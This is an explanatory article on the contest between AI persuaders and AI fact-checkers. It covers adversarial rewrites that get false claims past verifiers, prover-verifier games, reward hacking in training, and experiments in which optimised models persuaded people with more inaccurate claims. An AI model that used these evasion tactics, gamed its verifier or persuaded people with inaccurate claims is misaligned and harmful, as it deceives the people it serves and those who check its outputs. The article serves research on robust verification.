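# AI persuaders and AI fact-checkers trained against each other

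## What persuaders and verifiers are, and what keeping pace means

A persuader is an AI system optimised to get claims believed or accepted, whether or not they are true. A verifier is an AI system that judges whether a claim or an answer is true, and a fact-checker is a verifier that works on claims about the world. Most persuaders and verifiers now run on large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots. Each can supply training material for the other. A persuader's developer can keep only the wordings that got past the verifier, and the verifier's developer can label those same wordings correctly and retrain on them. Researchers call this repeated mutual improvement co-evolution.

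The same language model can serve as a persuader or a verifier, and a verifier built from one inherits its weaknesses. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on models as attackers, defenders and targets of attack. Studies of attacks on model-based detectors are still comparatively few but growing in number.

### One false claim in a fact-checking pipeline

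A fact-checking pipeline might be given the claim that the Malaysian plover, a shorebird, incubates its eggs for 50 days, when Wikipedia gives about 30. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) divides the checking of such a claim into claim detection, evidence retrieval and claim verification.

Claim detection picks out statements that are worth checking and can be checked. "Cubist art is beautiful" fails because it is subjective. The plover claim passes, though it would be a low priority for a newsroom. Retrieval then searches a trusted collection, here Wikipedia, and ideally returns the sentence saying that both parents incubate the eggs for about 30 days. Verification compares the claim's 50 days with Wikipedia's 30, finds a contradiction and gives a verdict. Many systems add a short justification, and *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes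 a system that turns the verdict into a full article like one a professional fact-checker might publish.

Guo and colleagues prefer the verdicts "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false", because many systems treat the source as trustworthy and only check whether the claim agrees with it. If somebody edited the plover's page to say 50 days, a system could compare the claim with the page correctly and still support a false claim.

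A persuader can also change the claim instead of the evidence. Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, had a language model rewrite the plover claim more vaguely, so that "the species" incubates its eggs for "approximately one and a half months". The rewrite is still false, but a verifier that had correctly rejected the original accepted it, even when given the right evidence. In a full pipeline, the rewrite would also hamper the earlier search for evidence, because "the species" doesn't identify the plover.

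Some pipelines have no retrieval stage to damage. *Show Me the Work* (2025), a study of what fact-checkers need from automated tools, cites an analysis that found only 31% of research papers aiming to automate fact-checking included a method for retrieving evidence. A system without evidence must judge a claim from its wording and what its model learned in training. Most readers, and probably such a system, would find 50 days about as plausible as 30.

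### Where the two sides meet

Researchers sometimes train both sides together on purpose. In *RADAR* (2026), a generator rewrites news to alter the facts, and a detector that can look up evidence tries to identify the altered stories. The system turns the detector's decisions into written critiques that guide the generator's next rewrites, and the detector trains on those rewrites. *A Symbolic Adversarial Learning Framework for Evolving Fake News Generation and Detection* (2025) describes a similar loop in which both sides revise their written instructions. The experimenters control both systems and know which facts the generator changed, so they have a correct label for each example.

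In public contests between publishers and checkers, a publisher may be a fixed attacker, whose text takes no account of the verifier, or an adaptive one, who changes the text after seeing how the verifier responds. Even a fixed attacker can make detectors perform worse. In *MPCG*, Chong, Tang and Tung (2025) simulated characters with different ideologies retelling claims over several rounds. The retellings were tailored to new audiences rather than to evading detectors, but the scores of commonly used detectors still fell by up to 49.7%.

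The least obvious setting is ordinary model training, where nobody sets out to build a persuader. A model answers a question, a verifier scores the answer, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the verifier accepts confident wrong answers, the model will tend to produce more of them. Engineers call it reward hacking when a model's score rises without the improvement the score was meant to measure. They respond by repairing the verifier and training the model against the repaired version. To learn whether a rising score reflects better answers, they need ground truth, meaning correct labels obtained independently of both systems. Without it, they can get a partial check from a held-out verifier, one the model never trained against.

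### Truth-tracking

A verifier can score well on a test set without checking facts if the false claims share a tone or a favourite phrase that it can detect. A persuader will then remove the phrase. A verifier should instead be truth-tracking, meaning that its verdict changes when the facts change and stays the same when only the wording changes. Researchers can test for this by changing the fact in a claim while keeping the rest of the wording, and by rewording a claim without changing the fact.

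The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). In *Knowledge and Scepticism*, a chapter abridged from that book, Nozick (1988) proposes that a true belief counts as knowledge if the person would not believe the proposition if it were false, and would believe it if it were true. A belief that meets both conditions "tracks the truth". One of Nozick's examples, borrowed from Gilbert Harman, is close to the rewording test. A dictator is killed, newspapers report it, and later editions falsely deny it. One man misses the denials and goes on believing the truth. On Nozick's account, he does not know that the dictator was killed, because reading the denials would have changed his mind even though the original report was true.

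Philosophers call the first condition sensitivity. Becker and Black, in their introduction to a volume on it, trace formulations earlier than Nozick's to Fred Dretske in 1971 and Alvin Goldman in 1976. Most epistemologists now reject sensitivity as a requirement for knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* explains the main reason, which is that sensitivity implies George can know he has hands but cannot know that he is not a handless victim of a deceiving demon. That objection matters much less for a verifier, because nobody has to decide whether the verifier *knows* anything, and a verifier that an opponent could deceive by controlling all its evidence has a weakness worth recording.

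Verifiers can do badly at changing their verdicts when the facts change. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) paired single claims with two nearly identical Wikipedia sentences, one supporting the claim and the other not. A model trained on FEVER, a standard collection of claims with Wikipedia evidence, changed its verdict in only 56% of these pairs. Adding such pairs to its training raised the figure to 86%.

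*Not Self-Decidable* (2026) asked language models to label statements, then to label them again after they were reworded without changing their meaning. When the simplest rewording just added neutral text around the statement, Claude Opus reversed its own label on 33% of contested statements and GPT-4o on 44%. On statements that a panel of models had labelled unanimously, the figures were 5% and 7%. The labels concerned what a verifier can check, not whether a claim is true, so these figures show how unstable a model's borderline judgements can be but don't measure fact-checking errors.

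A verifier can look impressive when tested only on true claims, or only on false ones, and still fail on the other kind. Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, tested both on claims containing numbers. A small model trained on unaltered claims tended to accept claims whether or not they were true. It accepted 96% of true claims whose number had been harmlessly restated, for example by writing it in words or adding "about", but caught only 9% of claims that had been altered to make them false. Another copy, trained with randomly replaced numbers, tended to reject claims whose numbers had changed, even when they were still true. It caught 81% of the falsified claims but accepted only 18% of true claims whose exact figure had become a range.

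A test that changes facts only in the claim can also mislead. Aarnes and Setty trained a model on all their alterations to claims, and it did well on both the original and altered claims. But when they left the claim alone and changed the number in the evidence, the model judged both versions correctly in only 54% of pairs, compared with 84% for the same model without this training. It had learned to check whether two numbers were roughly equal, so it accepted \$24.9 million as support for "more than \$25 million". Training on both kinds of change raised that share to 97%.

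### False, machine-written or manipulative

Whether a text is false, whether a machine wrote it, and whether it is manipulative are separate questions that people often mix up. A language model can write a correct sentence about plovers, a person can lie in neutral prose, and a campaigner can present an accurate statistic with appeals to patriotism and fear.

*The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (2019) discusses using stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, to identify who or what wrote a text and to detect misinformation. Earlier work had found that particular words are associated with human lies. True and false machine-written passages may differ much less in style, since one program can produce both in the same way. Detecting machine authorship also has limits, and even a perfect detector would not show whether a text is true.

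Whether a message is manipulative is a separate question from whether it is true. Guo and colleagues distinguish fact-checking from propaganda detection, which also considers a message's form and the intentions behind it. Leite and colleagues applied persuasion techniques to true and false claims and gave a verifier the correct evidence. On FEVER, a randomly chosen technique made the verifier accept 7% of the false claims it had correctly rejected and reject 39% of the true claims it had correctly accepted. Some of those rejections may be fair, because human annotators found that about a tenth of the rewrites no longer kept their original label, mostly because the evidence no longer settled the matter. But that is too few to account for 39%. The verifier seems to have treated rhetoric as a sign of falsehood, which an opponent could exploit to discredit accurate reports.

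### Measuring a successful attack

Suppose a verifier catches 80 of 100 false claims. A persuader then rewrites all 100, and the verifier misses 24 of the 80 it had caught. The attack success rate is the share of initially correct verdicts that become wrong after the rewriting, here $24/80 = 30\%$. If the verifier still misses the other 20 claims, its detection rate falls from 80% to 56%.

Both figures are needed because a worse verifier that catches 40 of 100 false claims and then loses 12 of them has the same attack success rate of 30%, but ends up detecting only 28%. A verifier that rejects everything would score perfectly on both figures, so a test must also include true claims to expose it. Leite and colleagues therefore report *evasion*, where false claims come to be judged true, separately from *sabotage*, where true claims come to be judged false. Work on training uses the related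 terms completeness and soundness. A verifier is complete if it accepts correct answers that are properly presented, and sound if it rejects incorrect answers however they are presented.

Many detectors give a score instead of a yes or no. The usual measure of their performance is the ROC-AUC, the chance that the detector ranks a random positive case, such as a false claim, above a random negative one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. A platform that acts on a detector's verdicts also has to choose a score threshold for flagging claims, which the ROC-AUC doesn't provide.

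Mistakes in the labels carry over into all of these measures. One successful attack that Leite and colleagues print rewrites the claim that *Honeymoon* is Lana Del Rey's third major-label record. The benchmark labels the claim false, but the evidence printed beside it describes the album as her "third major-label record". The verifier that accepted the rewrite is counted as fooled, though it appears to have been right.

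### Three meanings of keeping pace

"Keeping pace" can mean that the verifier is accurate against its current opponent, or that it is accurate against all past opponents, since anyone who remembers an old trick can still use it. It can also refer to how many attempts, or how much money, the next successful evasion takes. An invented example shows how a verifier can keep pace in one sense but not in another.

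| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the current persuader | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Average accuracy against all persuaders so far | 80% | 70% | 88% |
| Attempts needed for a new evasion | 10 | 10 | 200 |

Before round 2, the developer retrains the verifier only on the newest persuader's output. Accuracy against that persuader is high, but the verifier now catches only half of what the first persuader produces, and finding a new trick takes no more effort than before. Before round 3, the developer trains the verifier on the whole archive and improves retrieval, while the opponent puts far more resources into its attack. Accuracy against the current persuader drops, even though the verifier is much stronger overall.

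Experiments have shown a gap similar to the one between current and past opponents. One of Aarnes and Setty's models trained only on claims whose numbers had been changed from digits to words or from words to digits. It caught 97% of the falsified claims of that type, but only 8% of those in which the number had been negated. The model had never trained on negation, so it failed because of missing training data rather than forgetting, but an opponent that could choose its tactics would exploit either weakness in the same way.

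Wei and colleagues observe that most studies rely mainly on attack success rate, and that many give the attacker generous access and repeated feedback. They call for tests in which the attacker has a limited budget. Such limits matter because repeated tries raise the chance of success. If each rewrite had an independent 30% chance of success, an attacker with five tries would get through with probability $1 - 0.7^5$, or about 83%. In Leite and colleagues' data, the 7% evasion rate on FEVER was for one technique picked at random, while an attacker who could consult the verifier and submit the most damaging of 15 rewrites succeeded with 76% of the false claims. Fifteen independent tries at 7% each would give about 66%, so most of the attacker's advantage may come from being allowed to try again.

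## The game between persuader and verifier

Game theory can be used to work out where a contest like this leads. The analyst has to specify the players, the moves each can make, the order of play, and what each outcome is worth to each player. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues did this for spam filtering in *Adversarial Classification* (2004). At the time, they knew of no other systematic treatment of opponents who adapt to a classifier.

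### A spam filter that expects disguises

One player is a filter that labels messages as spam or legitimate. The other is a spammer, who can alter spam but not other people's mail. Each alteration lowers the spammer's score, and each spam message that gets through raises it by a fixed amount. In most of the experiments, a success added 20 units and each added or replaced word subtracted one, so the spammer could make about 20 changes per message before the penalties outweighed the gain. The penalty keeps the game realistic, because a spammer won't rewrite an advertisement so heavily that it no longer sells the product. A persuader faces a similar limit, because a false claim weakened until it is true will pass the verifier but won't mislead anybody.

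The filter starts out as naive Bayes, the standard method at the time. It gives each word a weight according to how much more common the word is in spam than in legitimate mail, and flags a message if the weights add up to more than a threshold. The spammer finds the cheapest set of changes that brings the total under the threshold, and makes them if they cost less than the gain. The improved filter that Dalvi and colleagues propose runs this calculation backwards. Given a message $x'$, it adds up the probabilities of all the original spam messages $x$ that the spammer's strategy $A$ would have turned into $x'$:

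$$P_A(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x \,:\, A(x) = x'} P(x \mid \text{spam})$$

A message with just enough innocent words to slip under the threshold now looks suspicious, because disguised spam would look exactly like that.

On a collection of 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones, the ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages. When the spammer could add words, the ordinary filter missed all 481, while the improved filter missed 93 and flagged no legitimate messages. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the improved one missed 164.

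The improved filter did this well partly because it was built for the exact attack it faced in the experiment. The spammer and the filter's designer know each other's costs and payoffs, the spammer knows every weight in the original filter, and nobody has tampered with the data used to train that filter. The spammer assumes that the filter has not been adjusted to counter the attack, and the designer of the improved filter assumes that the spammer is making the best possible attack on an unadjusted filter. Only the designer's assumption held in the experiment. A spammer who knew about the improved filter would have chosen different disguises.

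Dalvi and colleagues also looked for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone. They prove that one exists if turning one message into another either lowers the spammer's payoff by a single fixed amount or is impossible, but they leave the general case open. Finding this equilibrium requires the exact probability of every possible message, which neither side knows in practice.

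They then let the two sides keep taking turns, with the spammer approximating each new filter with a naive Bayes model. In the word-adding version, the filter's payoff never settled and kept alternating between two values. The spammer added the words that most strongly suggested legitimate email, which made them common in spam, so the next filter stopped counting them as signs of legitimate email. The spammer then dropped those words, they became rare in spam again, and the following filter went back to counting them.

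### Rotation and progress

An invented game with two tactics shows the same behaviour and is small enough to solve by hand. A developer has one verifier trained to catch tactic A and another trained to catch tactic B. The table gives the share of false claims each verifier catches.

| | Persuader uses A | Persuader uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier trained for A | 90% | 20% |
| Verifier trained for B | 40% | 80% |

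Suppose the developer deploys the verifier trained for A. The persuader switches to B, and the catch rate falls from 90% to 20%. The developer deploys the other verifier, which catches 80%. The persuader goes back to A, and the rate drops to 40%. The developer brings back the first verifier, and the rate returns to 90%. This cycle repeats forever if both sides keep choosing the best reply to the other's last move.

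The harm from the cycle depends on whether the persuader or the developer reacts faster. If the persuader switches within hours and the developer takes months, the catch rate will be 20% or 40% most of the time. Each update still raises it by 50 or 60 percentage points, so a developer who records only the effect of each update will see every one as a success.

The developer can do better by choosing a verifier at random for each claim. If $p$ is the share of claims that go to the verifier trained for A, the catch rates are

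$$\text{against A: } 0.9p + 0.4(1-p), \qquad \text{against B: } 0.2p + 0.8(1-p).$$

They are equal, at about 58%, when $p = 4/11$, or about 36%. Knowing these numbers doesn't help the persuader if it can't tell which verifier will judge a given claim. The persuader can also hold the developer to about 58% by using A about 55% of the time, so no other mixture of the two verifiers guarantees more. The guarantee covers only a single attempt, so a persuader that can try again will do better.

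Suppose the developer builds a third verifier that catches 70% of false claims whichever tactic the persuader uses. If the developer deploys it and leaves it in place, the cycle ends because the persuader gains nothing by switching tactics, and the guaranteed catch rate rises from 58% to 70%. But a developer who always picks the best verifier against the latest tactic would never deploy it, because one of the specialists always scores 80% or 90% on that test. The developer would choose the third verifier only by comparing each verifier's worst result or by testing on past tactics as well. On an equal mixture of A and B, the three verifiers catch 55%, 60% and 70% of false claims.

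Rotation between tactics therefore has to be measured separately from absolute progress. During the cycle, the score against the current tactic jumps up and down, while the worst-case score of whichever verifier is in use never exceeds 40%. The third verifier is a real improvement, even though on the day of its release it would score lower than the specialist the developer could have released instead.

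### Who moves first

The developer could commit to a verifier assuming that the persuader will study it and make the best possible reply, instead of reacting to the persuader's last move. Game theorists call the outcome a Stackelberg equilibrium, with the developer as leader and the persuader as follower. In the invented game, a developer who leads and must pick one verifier would expect the three verifiers to catch 20%, 40% and 70%, and would choose the third from the start.

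*Strategic Classification* (2015) credits Brückner and Scheffer with bringing this kind of game into research on classifiers under attack. *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (2022) proves that an equilibrium exists when the leader is a neural network with bounded weights and the follower can change each input by no more than a fixed numerical distance. The network at that equilibrium also solves adversarial training, which fits a network to the worst permitted changes. A numerical distance makes sense for image pixels, but claims have no obvious equivalent, since adding "not" can reverse a claim's meaning while a complete rewrite can preserve it.

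The order of moves matters even more when the persuader supplies an argument for the verifier to check. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, study a persuader of this kind, which they call a prover. Let $x$ be a question, $f(x)$ its correct answer (1 for yes, 0 for no), $p(x)$ the prover's message and $v$ the verifier's verdict. They call a verifier complete and sound if

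$$\text{completeness:}\quad \text{for some } p \text{ and all } x,\; v(x, p(x)) = f(x)$$

$$\text{soundness:}\quad \text{for all } p \text{ and all } x,\; v(x, p(x)) = 1 \text{ implies } f(x) = 1.$$

Completeness needs only one good prover to exist, while soundness has to hold against every prover.

Training rewards the verifier for answering correctly and the prover for getting a "yes", whether or not "yes" is correct. Their interests therefore coincide when the correct answer is "yes" and conflict when it is "no". *Strategic Classification* makes a similar point about admissions, where a good student and a good college both gain from an offer. A competent fact-checker and a publisher with an accurate story likewise both gain when the story is approved, so a model of pure conflict would leave out the verifier's role in approving accurate claims.

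Anil and colleagues compare eight versions of the game, which differ in who commits to a strategy first and when the players learn the question. In four of them, the verifier's strategy can depend on the particular question. This rules them out, because the game then has a useless solution in which the verifier gives the known answer to that question and never learns to check anything.

In another version the prover commits first, before either player learns the question, and here the best strategy for the prover is to send messages that carry no information. Suppose that the correct answer is yes for half of the questions. The prover's loss is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability that the verifier gives to "yes". If the messages are uninformative, the best verifier always answers 50%, and the prover's loss is $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$. Suppose instead that half of the messages indicate an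 80% chance of yes and the other half a 20% chance. The verifier will learn to read them, and the prover's average loss will rise to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-\ln 0.8 - \ln 0.2) \approx 0.92.$$

Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda strategy of releasing so much material that people can't tell what is true. The failure depends on the prover's payoff. A prover rewarded in proportion to $q$ would be indifferent between the two cases, because $q$ averages 50% in both.

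If both players commit at the same time, before learning the question, a complete and sound verifier paired with a suitable prover is a Nash equilibrium. Unfortunately, a verifier that ignores all messages, paired with a prover that sends useless ones, is also an equilibrium, because neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

The two remaining versions, in which the verifier commits before anyone learns the question, have only good equilibria. If a verifier were not complete and sound, its developer could switch to one that was, and the prover would then do best by supplying correct proofs wherever they exist. This argument assumes that a complete and sound verifier is available.

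Anil and colleagues tested the idea on small images containing a red or blue plus sign. The verifier could see only part of each image, and the prover's messages indicated where to look. A verifier may score well during training by relying on some quirk in those messages that gives the answer away, so the researchers froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it. This imitates a game in which the verifier moves first. The frozen verifier still accepted every correct case and rejected every incorrect one. When the researchers optimised the messages directly, it rejected 99% of incorrect cases, while a verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted all of them.

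### What the theorem for language models assumes

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapts the game to written solutions of problems with known answers. The prover has a helpful role, in which it earns more for any correct solution than for any incorrect one, and a sneaky role, in which this ordering is reversed. When the prover writes the kind of solution its role calls for, it earns more the higher the verifier scores that solution. The verifier scores each solution from 0 to 1 and loses points for misjudging solutions from either role.

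Their Theorem 1 concerns a game in which the verifier leads and the prover can be any fixed rule that assigns a solution to each problem. It states that a verifier and a helpful prover are complete and sound if and only if they belong to a Stackelberg equilibrium. They are complete if the helpful prover always gives a correct solution that the verifier fully accepts, and sound if the verifier gives every incorrect solution a score of zero.

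If the pair is complete and sound, the verifier makes no mistakes and neither role can earn more by changing, so the players are at an equilibrium. To prove the converse, suppose the verifier gives some incorrect solution a score above zero. If the sneaky prover is not already doing at least as well on that problem, it can earn more by switching to this solution. If it is already getting incorrect solutions past the verifier, the verifier is making mistakes and losing points. Either way, the players are not at an equilibrium.

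The last step works only if the verifier makes no mistakes at equilibrium. The proof assumes this, which in effect means assuming that a perfect checker is among the available verifiers. That assumption is reasonable for school arithmetic, but much less so for a fact-checker that has no evidence on how long a plover incubates its eggs.

A persuader, unlike a sneaky prover, is rewarded for acceptance alone and may be truthful when that is convenient. The theorem doesn't cover that payoff. If a verifier accepted everything and the persuader happened to give only correct solutions, neither would gain by changing, although the verifier would be completely unsound. Rewarding the prover for finding *incorrect* solutions that pass exposes such a verifier.

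Kirchner and colleagues say that neural networks don't satisfy the theorem's conditions. The theorem assumes fixed rules, but language models choose their words partly at random and can represent only some of the possible rules. There is also no known guarantee that training will find a Stackelberg equilibrium efficiently, so the researchers improve one side at a time and aim for an approximate, local one.

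The second of these failures is probably the most serious for a deployed verifier. If the sneaky prover can't find a certain misleading argument, the two sides may reach an equilibrium even though the verifier would still fall for it. A more capable persuader could find that argument later. Anil and colleagues also warn that deploying such a system before it reaches equilibrium could lead to unexpected behaviour.

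### Cycling, forgetting and loss of signal

Programmers ran contests of this kind long before language models existed. *Substitution of the Fittest* (Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge, 2021) describes how Hillis used simulated evolution in 1990 to design networks that sort lists of numbers. He evolved the test lists as well, favouring those the networks failed to sort, instead of using random ones. The results improved markedly, and many others adopted the method, but they soon found that two evolving populations could also get stuck in cycles or stop improving altogether.

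Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, describe cycling as the most common outcome in such experiments, including those with simulated predator and prey robots. Each side abandons a strategy when the other finds a counter to it, then rediscovers it once the other stops using that counter. A similar cycle occurs among side-blotched lizards. A steady score isn't enough to identify a cycle, because scores can stay steady when neither side is improving or when both are improving at the same rate. Biologists call the second case the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

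Whether a contest cycles depends partly on the game. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, call a game transitive if every player has a rating and the difference in ratings determines the result. In such a game, beating a stronger opponent is always progress. In a cyclic game such as rock-paper-scissors, wins against some opponents come with losses against others. The paper proves that any game in which both players have the same options and one's gain is the other's loss is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. The theorem doesn't directly cover a persuader and a verifier, because their options differ, but the distinction is still useful. Better evidence retrieval may help a verifier against nearly every tactic, while learning to spot the phrase the persuader currently uses most helps only until that phrase changes.

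Chess programs avoid much of this trouble. They improve through self-play, in which a program trains against copies of itself. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in games where one side's gain is the other's loss and both can see everything. When information is hidden, as in poker, self-play can oscillate and produce players that are easy to exploit. The contest between persuader and verifier is closer to poker, because the persuader may know that a claim is false while the verifier doesn't.

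Forgetting makes cycles possible. *How Fitness Aggregation Methods Affect the Performance of Competitive CoEAs* defines forgetting as the loss of good characteristics that the current opponents don't reward. If no persuader is using tactic A, training doesn't penalize a verifier for losing the ability to catch it, and the loss shows up only when a persuader uses A again.

Training can also stall when one side is too far ahead, which researchers call disengagement. If a verifier returns only a yes or no and rejects all of a persuader's 1,000 rewrites, the persuader's developer can't tell which came closest to succeeding. If it accepts all 1,000, the developer can't tell which were best. Graded scores help, but only up to a point. In the Elo system for rating chess players, which Balduzzi and colleagues use as an example, the probability of winning is an S-shaped function of the difference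 in ratings. For a player who already wins 99% of games, a small improvement raises that probability only about a twenty-fifth as much as it would in an even match.

Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge demonstrate disengagement using two populations of 100-digit binary strings. In each contest, the string with more ones wins. When random mutation treated both sides equally, both reached the maximum of 100 ones. When mutation heavily favoured one side, that side got so far ahead that every contest had the same result, and selection stopped working. Mutation alone would be expected to move the two populations towards about 25 and 75 ones.

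One remedy is to stop rewarding total victory. In a method that Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge describe, a competitor that wins a share $x$ of its contests receives the score

$$\frac{2x}{u} - \frac{x^2}{u^2},$$

where the experimenter sets $u$ between 0.5 and 1. At $u = 1$, more wins always bring a higher score. At $u = 0.5$, the score peaks for competitors that win exactly half of their contests and falls to zero for those that win all of them. Applied to persuaders, this would favour rewrites that fool about half of a group of verifiers, which leave the verifiers with something to learn from.

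### Training against past opponents

The standard remedy for cycling and forgetting is to keep old opponents and continue training against them. Rosin and Belew introduced a "hall of fame" in 1997 that archives the best competitor of each generation, and later generations compete against the archive as well as their contemporaries. Fictitious self-play applies the same idea to learning programs by drawing opponents evenly from all past versions. Kirchner and colleagues likewise train each new verifier on solutions from a mixture of earlier provers.

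*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. The researchers first had a language model write and revise a separate program to fight each of 294 human-written opponents. Collectively, these programs beat or tied with 96% of the opponents, but a single program beat or tied with only 28% on average, which made them specialists like the two verifiers in the invented game.

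The researchers then evolved programs in rounds, each against the champions of earlier rounds. Training against up to ten previous champions instead of only the latest one reduced the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles by 77%. The programs also became better, on average, against human-written programs they had not seen in training. They improved even when they trained against only the latest champion, so a contest can produce cycles and absolute progress at the same time.

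*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out that drawing evenly from a growing archive of past opponents wastes many matches on weak ones, which teach the learner little. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, instead chose opponents according to how often they won. As *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) explains, its training also included "exploiters", some of which were trained only to find weaknesses in the main program. The equivalent for a verifier would be a persuader trained only to beat the verifier's current version, used alongside an archive of older persuaders.

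An archive can also become a fixed test that competitors learn to pass. Simione and Nolfi cite a 1998 experiment in which robots that had evolved against a hall of fame improved against its members but were less effective than robots that had evolved without one. Simione and Nolfi call this historical progress (progress against past opponents) without global progress (progress against all possible opponents).

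Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, are more positive about archives. They compared four methods in much longer runs with predator and prey robots, and all four eventually produced global progress. The three that used archives still went backwards at times. The fourth used no archive. It trained robots against ten opponents at a time and kept the changed robots only if they outperformed existing ones against the full set of 80. On a scale where 0 means no capture and 1 means an instant capture, its best predators averaged 0.57 against the best prey from all four methods, compared with 0.28 for predators from the basic archive method.

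A developer could follow the same rule by deploying a retrained verifier only if it also does better against persuaders left out of its training. In the invented game, testing on both tactics would have been enough to identify the third verifier, but someone would still have had to build it. An archive can't produce such a verifier if the model lacks the capacity or the evidence to catch both tactics at once.

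## What happens when only the persuader is optimised

In the simplest version of the contest, the persuader adapts while nobody retrains or warns the evaluator. Researchers have studied this case with human evaluators and with automated verifiers.

### Training a model to change people's minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement twice, on a scale from 0 to 100. Between the ratings, most participants chatted with a language model instructed to argue for the statement, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues.

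The researchers trained models for persuasion in two ways. In fine-tuning, a model learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. The other method used a reward model, a second model that learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. At each turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This increased the average shift produced by a small Llama model, which anyone can download, from about 6 percentage points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger commercial model. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar to leave much choice.

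The model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. Telling it to supply facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values shifted opinion less than that general instruction did, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

The researchers used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but accuracy usually fell where persuasion rose.

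| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama models on persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Choosing Llama models' replies with the reward model | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Replacing the August 2024 GPT-4o with the March 2025 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |

Instructing the models to supply facts reduced accuracy more. The share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 GPT-4o, and from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5 in one of the experiments.

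The false claims may not have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. This was a mild test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But in the wider data, among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more false claims were also no more persuasive. A likely explanation is that listeners respond to the amount of information, and a model that has to produce a lot of it runs out of accurate facts.

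In the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be the most persuasive, the AI made an average of 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. A person in one of these 500 conversations therefore received about 16 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones, compared with about 5 and 1 overall. Optimisation increased both, but inaccurate claims grew proportionally more.

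### Why experts lost

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The strongest human group was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than they did.

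Many of the debaters then spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. They began to use more facts, but their gain of one point was too small to distinguish from chance. Slowing the AI down worked much better. Normally it sent about 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held it to the debaters' pace, around 50 words every 92 seconds, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. At that pace it made about 12 checkable claims in a conversation, down from about 37.

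Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for 75%. Listeners' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. As verifiers, these listeners were far more sensitive to how many claims they heard than to whether the claims were true, so a developer who selects persuaders for winning their agreement is barely selecting for accuracy.

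The effects extended to small donations. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, and professional fundraisers each asked participants to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants were also paid volunteers who talked to strangers for a median of 14 minutes, which few people would do about politics in their own time.

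### Persuasion that nobody intended

Ordinary training can produce persuaders by accident, an effect studied mostly in chatbots. The standard way to train chatbots is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a sample of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their judgements and then serves as the verifier. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers that sound right, the reward model can learn to score such answers highly.

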